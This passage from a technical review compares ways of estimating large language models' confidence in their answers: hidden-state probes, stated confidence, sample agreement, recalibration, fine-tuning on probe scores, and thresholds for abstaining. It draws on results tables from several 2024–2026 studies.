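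A probe trained on labels can still be poorly calibrated. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues ranked answers fairly well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.341 over 16 combinations of model and register. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135, which is still high.

### An early comparison on shared questions

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compares five kinds of confidence score on eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. In one task, the models judged short statements based on Wikipedia facts, half of which the researchers had made false by swapping in another name. In the other, the researchers used each score to predict from a PopQA question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The scores were a probe, average log-probability, stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when asked about the statement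 or question, and, for PopQA only, agreement among ten sampled answers.

Mahaut and colleagues found that probes were the most reliable method overall, but that stated confidence and agreement between samples were workable alternatives for models tuned to follow instructions. They measured only how well each method ranked answers, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Platt scaling would not have improved the results for stated confidence, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

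The probes also had the advantage of training on about 54,000 labelled statements or 11,000 labelled questions from the same dataset as the test, while the other scores used no labels. They had another advantage on PopQA, where the log-probability score measured how predictable the question's wording was instead of the answer's, which makes it a poor stand-in for perplexity.

### Forecasting the news

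The more recent *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) separates ranking from calibration unusually well. It tests Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, on questions such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts included news articles, and the model reasoned before giving an answer and a probability. The model was told in the prompt that its probability would be scored with a Brier-type rule.

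The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states from the reasoning and tested it on 302 questions with ten responses each. They also tested the forecaster on questions from two new sources, and trained probes for two general-purpose GLM models:

| Model and questions | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, main test | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
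| Forecaster, Sky Sports | – | – | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Forecaster, Al Jazeera | – | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test, the forecaster's probe and its stated probability rank answers equally well, but the probe has less than half the calibration error. The stated probabilities are nearly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75.

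A fitted curve can correct this kind of error, but Sarfati and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated probabilities in any row of the table. Since the two scores rank answers equally well, recalibration could probably remove most of the 0.049 gap on the main test. The probe keeps its advantage on the new sources, where a curve fitted to the old questions might not work, but the gap there is smaller (0.025 and 0.038).

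The type of probe also mattered. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. The probe in the table instead uses how the entries of the hidden state vary together over the text. The researchers tried three types of probe at 36 layers and seven positions. They seem to have chosen this one based on its results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its reported performance.

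For the GLM models, the probe also leads on ranking, which recalibration can't explain. In some responses, the text the probe used already contained a draft answer or a probability. Without those responses, the probe's AUROC lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate stated confidence in a separate test on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. They fitted the probe on a different set of maths problems. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143 for the probe. But the probe still ranked solutions better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a score based on token probabilities.

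### Giving the stated confidence the same labels

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, applied isotonic regression to stated confidence and to a version of P(True) on seven datasets. Their scores predict how often the model gets a question right, and not whether one particular answer is right. If 70 of 100 sampled answers are correct, the ideal score is 0.7. The error measure is a Brier score, with that share in place of the usual 1 or 0. These are the results on an easier and a harder set of factual questions:

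| Dataset | Model | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | P(True), recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | Olmo-3-7B | 0.274 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

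On SimpleQA, the probe seems to beat raw stated confidence by 0.16 to 0.44, but recalibrating the stated confidence removes nearly all of this advantage. The models almost never answer these questions correctly, so a recalibration curve that lowers every score to a few percent does nearly as well as anything else. On TriviaQA, the probe still does better than recalibrated stated confidence for Olmo and Qwen, but worse for gpt-oss-20b.

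The probe had the lowest error on all seven datasets for Olmo, on five for Qwen and on none for gpt-oss-20b. Yang and colleagues still recommend the probe where computation matters, because it runs before the model writes anything, while obtaining the stated confidence takes about as much computation as generating a response.

### The wording of the request

A stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. The rank correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers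 and choices, all below the minimum of 0.60 that the paper had set in advance.

The low figures for the number format partly reflect a ceiling effect, since about 87% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the models' replies were also inconsistent across formats. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or higher.

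Rewording a question can also change a model's confidence, even when the fact is the same. This often happened when Mahaut and colleagues paraphrased statements and questions or translated them into French and Polish.

The Qwen2.5 study also compared the signals after recalibration, on 842 questions for which it had all three:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
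| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of right answers in each confidence bin and the overall share. Higher is better. The models got 28% of these questions right, so a score of 28% for every question would have an ECE and a resolution of zero. Recalibrated stated confidence also stays near the average, so it looks as well calibrated as the probe but separates right answers from wrong ones much less well. Agreement between samples has the worst ECE and the best Brier score.

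Much like a semantic entropy probe, the probe in this study predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, so a correctness probe might have done better. The authors also warn against overinterpreting the probe, because in 9 of 11 groups of factual questions, at the first layer where it worked, it did no better than a classifier based on the words of the question.

### When the stated number is almost constant

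Recalibration helps little if a model's stated confidence barely ranks right answers above wrong ones, which may be the case for small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B to answer 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The stated confidence was close to the maximum in 97.7% of replies, and its AUROC was 0.554. Because the model got 57% of the questions right, recalibration would give almost every answer a score of about 57%.

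Linear probes on the same model scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token, which roughly matches the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that Cacioli cites from earlier work. Part of this lead over stated confidence is achievable without hidden states, since the entropy of the first output token reached 0.701 without any training.

Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to state a confidence that matched the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. A first attempt, planned in advance, failed because a filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Without the filter, the AUROC of the stated confidence rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The model also stated only two confidence values. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95%, and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. The stated values are miscalibrated, but a simple curve could now correct them.

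Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar collapse on multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had planted a wrong result in an earlier step. The models' stated confidence fell into two values with indistinguishable error rates. A probe detected whether the context contained a planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. But it was near chance at predicting whether that error would lead to a wrong final answer, so it would not have been a good replacement for stated confidence either.

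### Before and after the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence before and after the model answers, on nine datasets of facts, logic and maths. Stated confidence was usually somewhat better afterwards. The clearest gain was for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths, where the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and the ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. For five open models, Kale also trained linear probes at every eighth layer. The table gives the best probe's improvement over stated confidence at the same stage:

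| Domain | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Maths | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

Kale used the raw stated confidence here, so the reductions in ECE may be largely due to the probe being trained on labels. The gains in AUROC are more reliable evidence that the probe ranks answers better, since recalibrating the stated confidence would barely change its ranking.

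Calibration was best at around layers 16 to 24, which is 50% to 75% of the depth of a 32-layer model, and often got worse in the last layers. Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two reasoning models they studied, where calibration and ranking were both best at roughly 60% to 65% of the depth.

Probes applied after the answer were better, so Kale trained a regression to predict their scores from the hidden state before the answer. The regression recovered much of the later probes' improvement in calibration and transferred to other datasets in the same domain.

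### Writing the probe's score into the text

Xi and colleagues, whose probe did little better than majority vote at choosing among answers, found a way to get its scores to users who see only a model's text. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, with written reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe scores each response from the hidden state just before the answer.
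3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, including any mention of it in the reasoning. A second model then rejects responses whose wording clashes with the new number.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

In one response, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The edited response keeps York but lowers the confidence to 66. The model therefore learns to change its stated confidence without learning new facts.

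These are the results for Qwen3-14B. The "new data" columns average three other sets of factual questions:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, new data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
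| Fine-tuned on the average probe score per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression corrects the calibration at least as well as fine-tuning on individual probe scores. On new data it leaves an ECE of 0.274, more than twice that of fine-tuning. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the new ones, so a stated confidence of 95 corresponds to a very different chance of being right on the new data, and a curve fitted to TriviaQA doesn't account for that change. Xi and colleagues did not refit the curve on the new datasets. Refitting it with a few dozen labels from each might have removed much of the ECE, but could not have raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78.

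The improvement came from the edited confidence numbers. Fine-tuning on the same responses without changing the confidence still gave an ECE of 0.522 on new data.

ConfTuner trains the model's final confidence figure directly on whether its answers were right, without using a probe. It had a higher AUROC on new data than fine-tuning on probe scores did, so most of the benefit is available from labels alone, at least for someone who can train the model. But the model's final figure sometimes contradicted its reasoning. When the reasoning also stated a confidence, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of responses, compared with 0.1% after fine-tuning on probe scores.

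Xi and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the probe's score with a better estimate of accuracy, the actual share of right answers to each question. The ECE on new data was then 0.227. They suggest that the probe's scores are easier for a model to learn because they depend only on information already in its hidden states.

Only someone with the model's weights can do this training, so people who use the model as a text-only service depend on the provider to do it. Every user then gets the better confidence at no extra cost. Until then, users can recalibrate the stated figures with labels from their own questions, but this won't improve the ranking of answers. The fine-tuned model also learns the probe's systematic errors. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe gave those answers an average score of 0.67.

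### Setting a threshold for abstaining

A system that abstains needs a rule for when to do so. Obeso and colleagues fixed the share of true entities that their detector could wrongly flag, but an operator may care more about the error rate among the answers that users see. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, start from a target for that error rate. They sort labelled answers by risk score and choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target.

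Suppose the target error rate is 10% and there are 100 labelled answers. The 40 answers with the lowest risk include 2 errors, the lowest 60 include 6, and the lowest 80 include 14. The threshold goes at the 60th answer, so the system will answer about 60% of new questions. If 15% of those new answers are wrong, the system misses its target by 5 percentage points.

This procedure doesn't need calibrated probabilities. As *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* points out, a strictly increasing recalibration leaves every possible set of accepted answers unchanged. The procedure depends on how the scores rank the answers, especially those that look safest. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, so it can be high even when the safest-looking answers are ranked poorly.

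Tied scores can prevent a system from reaching a target error rate. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and some of them were wrong. If 15% of the answers in such a group are wrong, no threshold on semantic entropy can bring the error rate down to 5%, because the system must accept the whole group or none of it. Stated confidence has the same problem when it is nearly always at the maximum.

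The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The probe ran before the model answered, and a logistic regression combined its score with semantic entropy. To judge the thresholds, they used what they call target calibration error (TCE), the average gap between the target and the actual error rate for targets from 5% to 30%. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Model | AUROC: semantic entropy | AUROC: probe | AUROC: both | TCE: semantic entropy | TCE: probe | TCE: both |
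|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Which method does better often depends on the measure. For Qwen, the probe has the higher AUROC, but semantic entropy meets the targets more closely. For Gemma, the AUROCs are equal, but semantic entropy misses its targets by almost three times as much as the probe does. Averaged over the four models, semantic entropy leads on AUROC (0.826 to 0.801) and the probe leads on TCE (0.061 to 0.084). The probe's lead on TCE is due to Gemma alone. Without Gemma, semantic entropy averages 0.041 and the probe 0.057.

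Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to an entropy score generally helps. The benefit is clearest for the average log-probability, which needs only one answer. On TriviaQA, adding the probe raised its average AUROC from 0.646 to 0.806 and cut its TCE from 0.189 to 0.062. But the probe alone scored 0.801 and 0.061, so the log-probability contributed very little.

The case for adding the probe to semantic entropy is weaker. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the combination had a lower average AUROC than semantic entropy alone (0.744 against 0.760) and a higher TCE (0.156 against 0.109). One likely cause is that the researchers trained the combination on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe performs better on its own training questions than on new ones, so the logistic regression may have given the probe too much weight.

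The thresholds were also rough, since the researchers set each one using only 150 labelled answers and tested it on another 150. If a system accepts 40 of the test answers, one extra error changes the error rate by 2.5 percentage points. On the hardest dataset, open-ended medical questions that the models got right only 17% to 23% of the time, most methods missed their targets by 0.3 or more. Part of this miss comes from the scoring rule, which gives a system that abstains on every question the error rate it would have had if it had answered them all.
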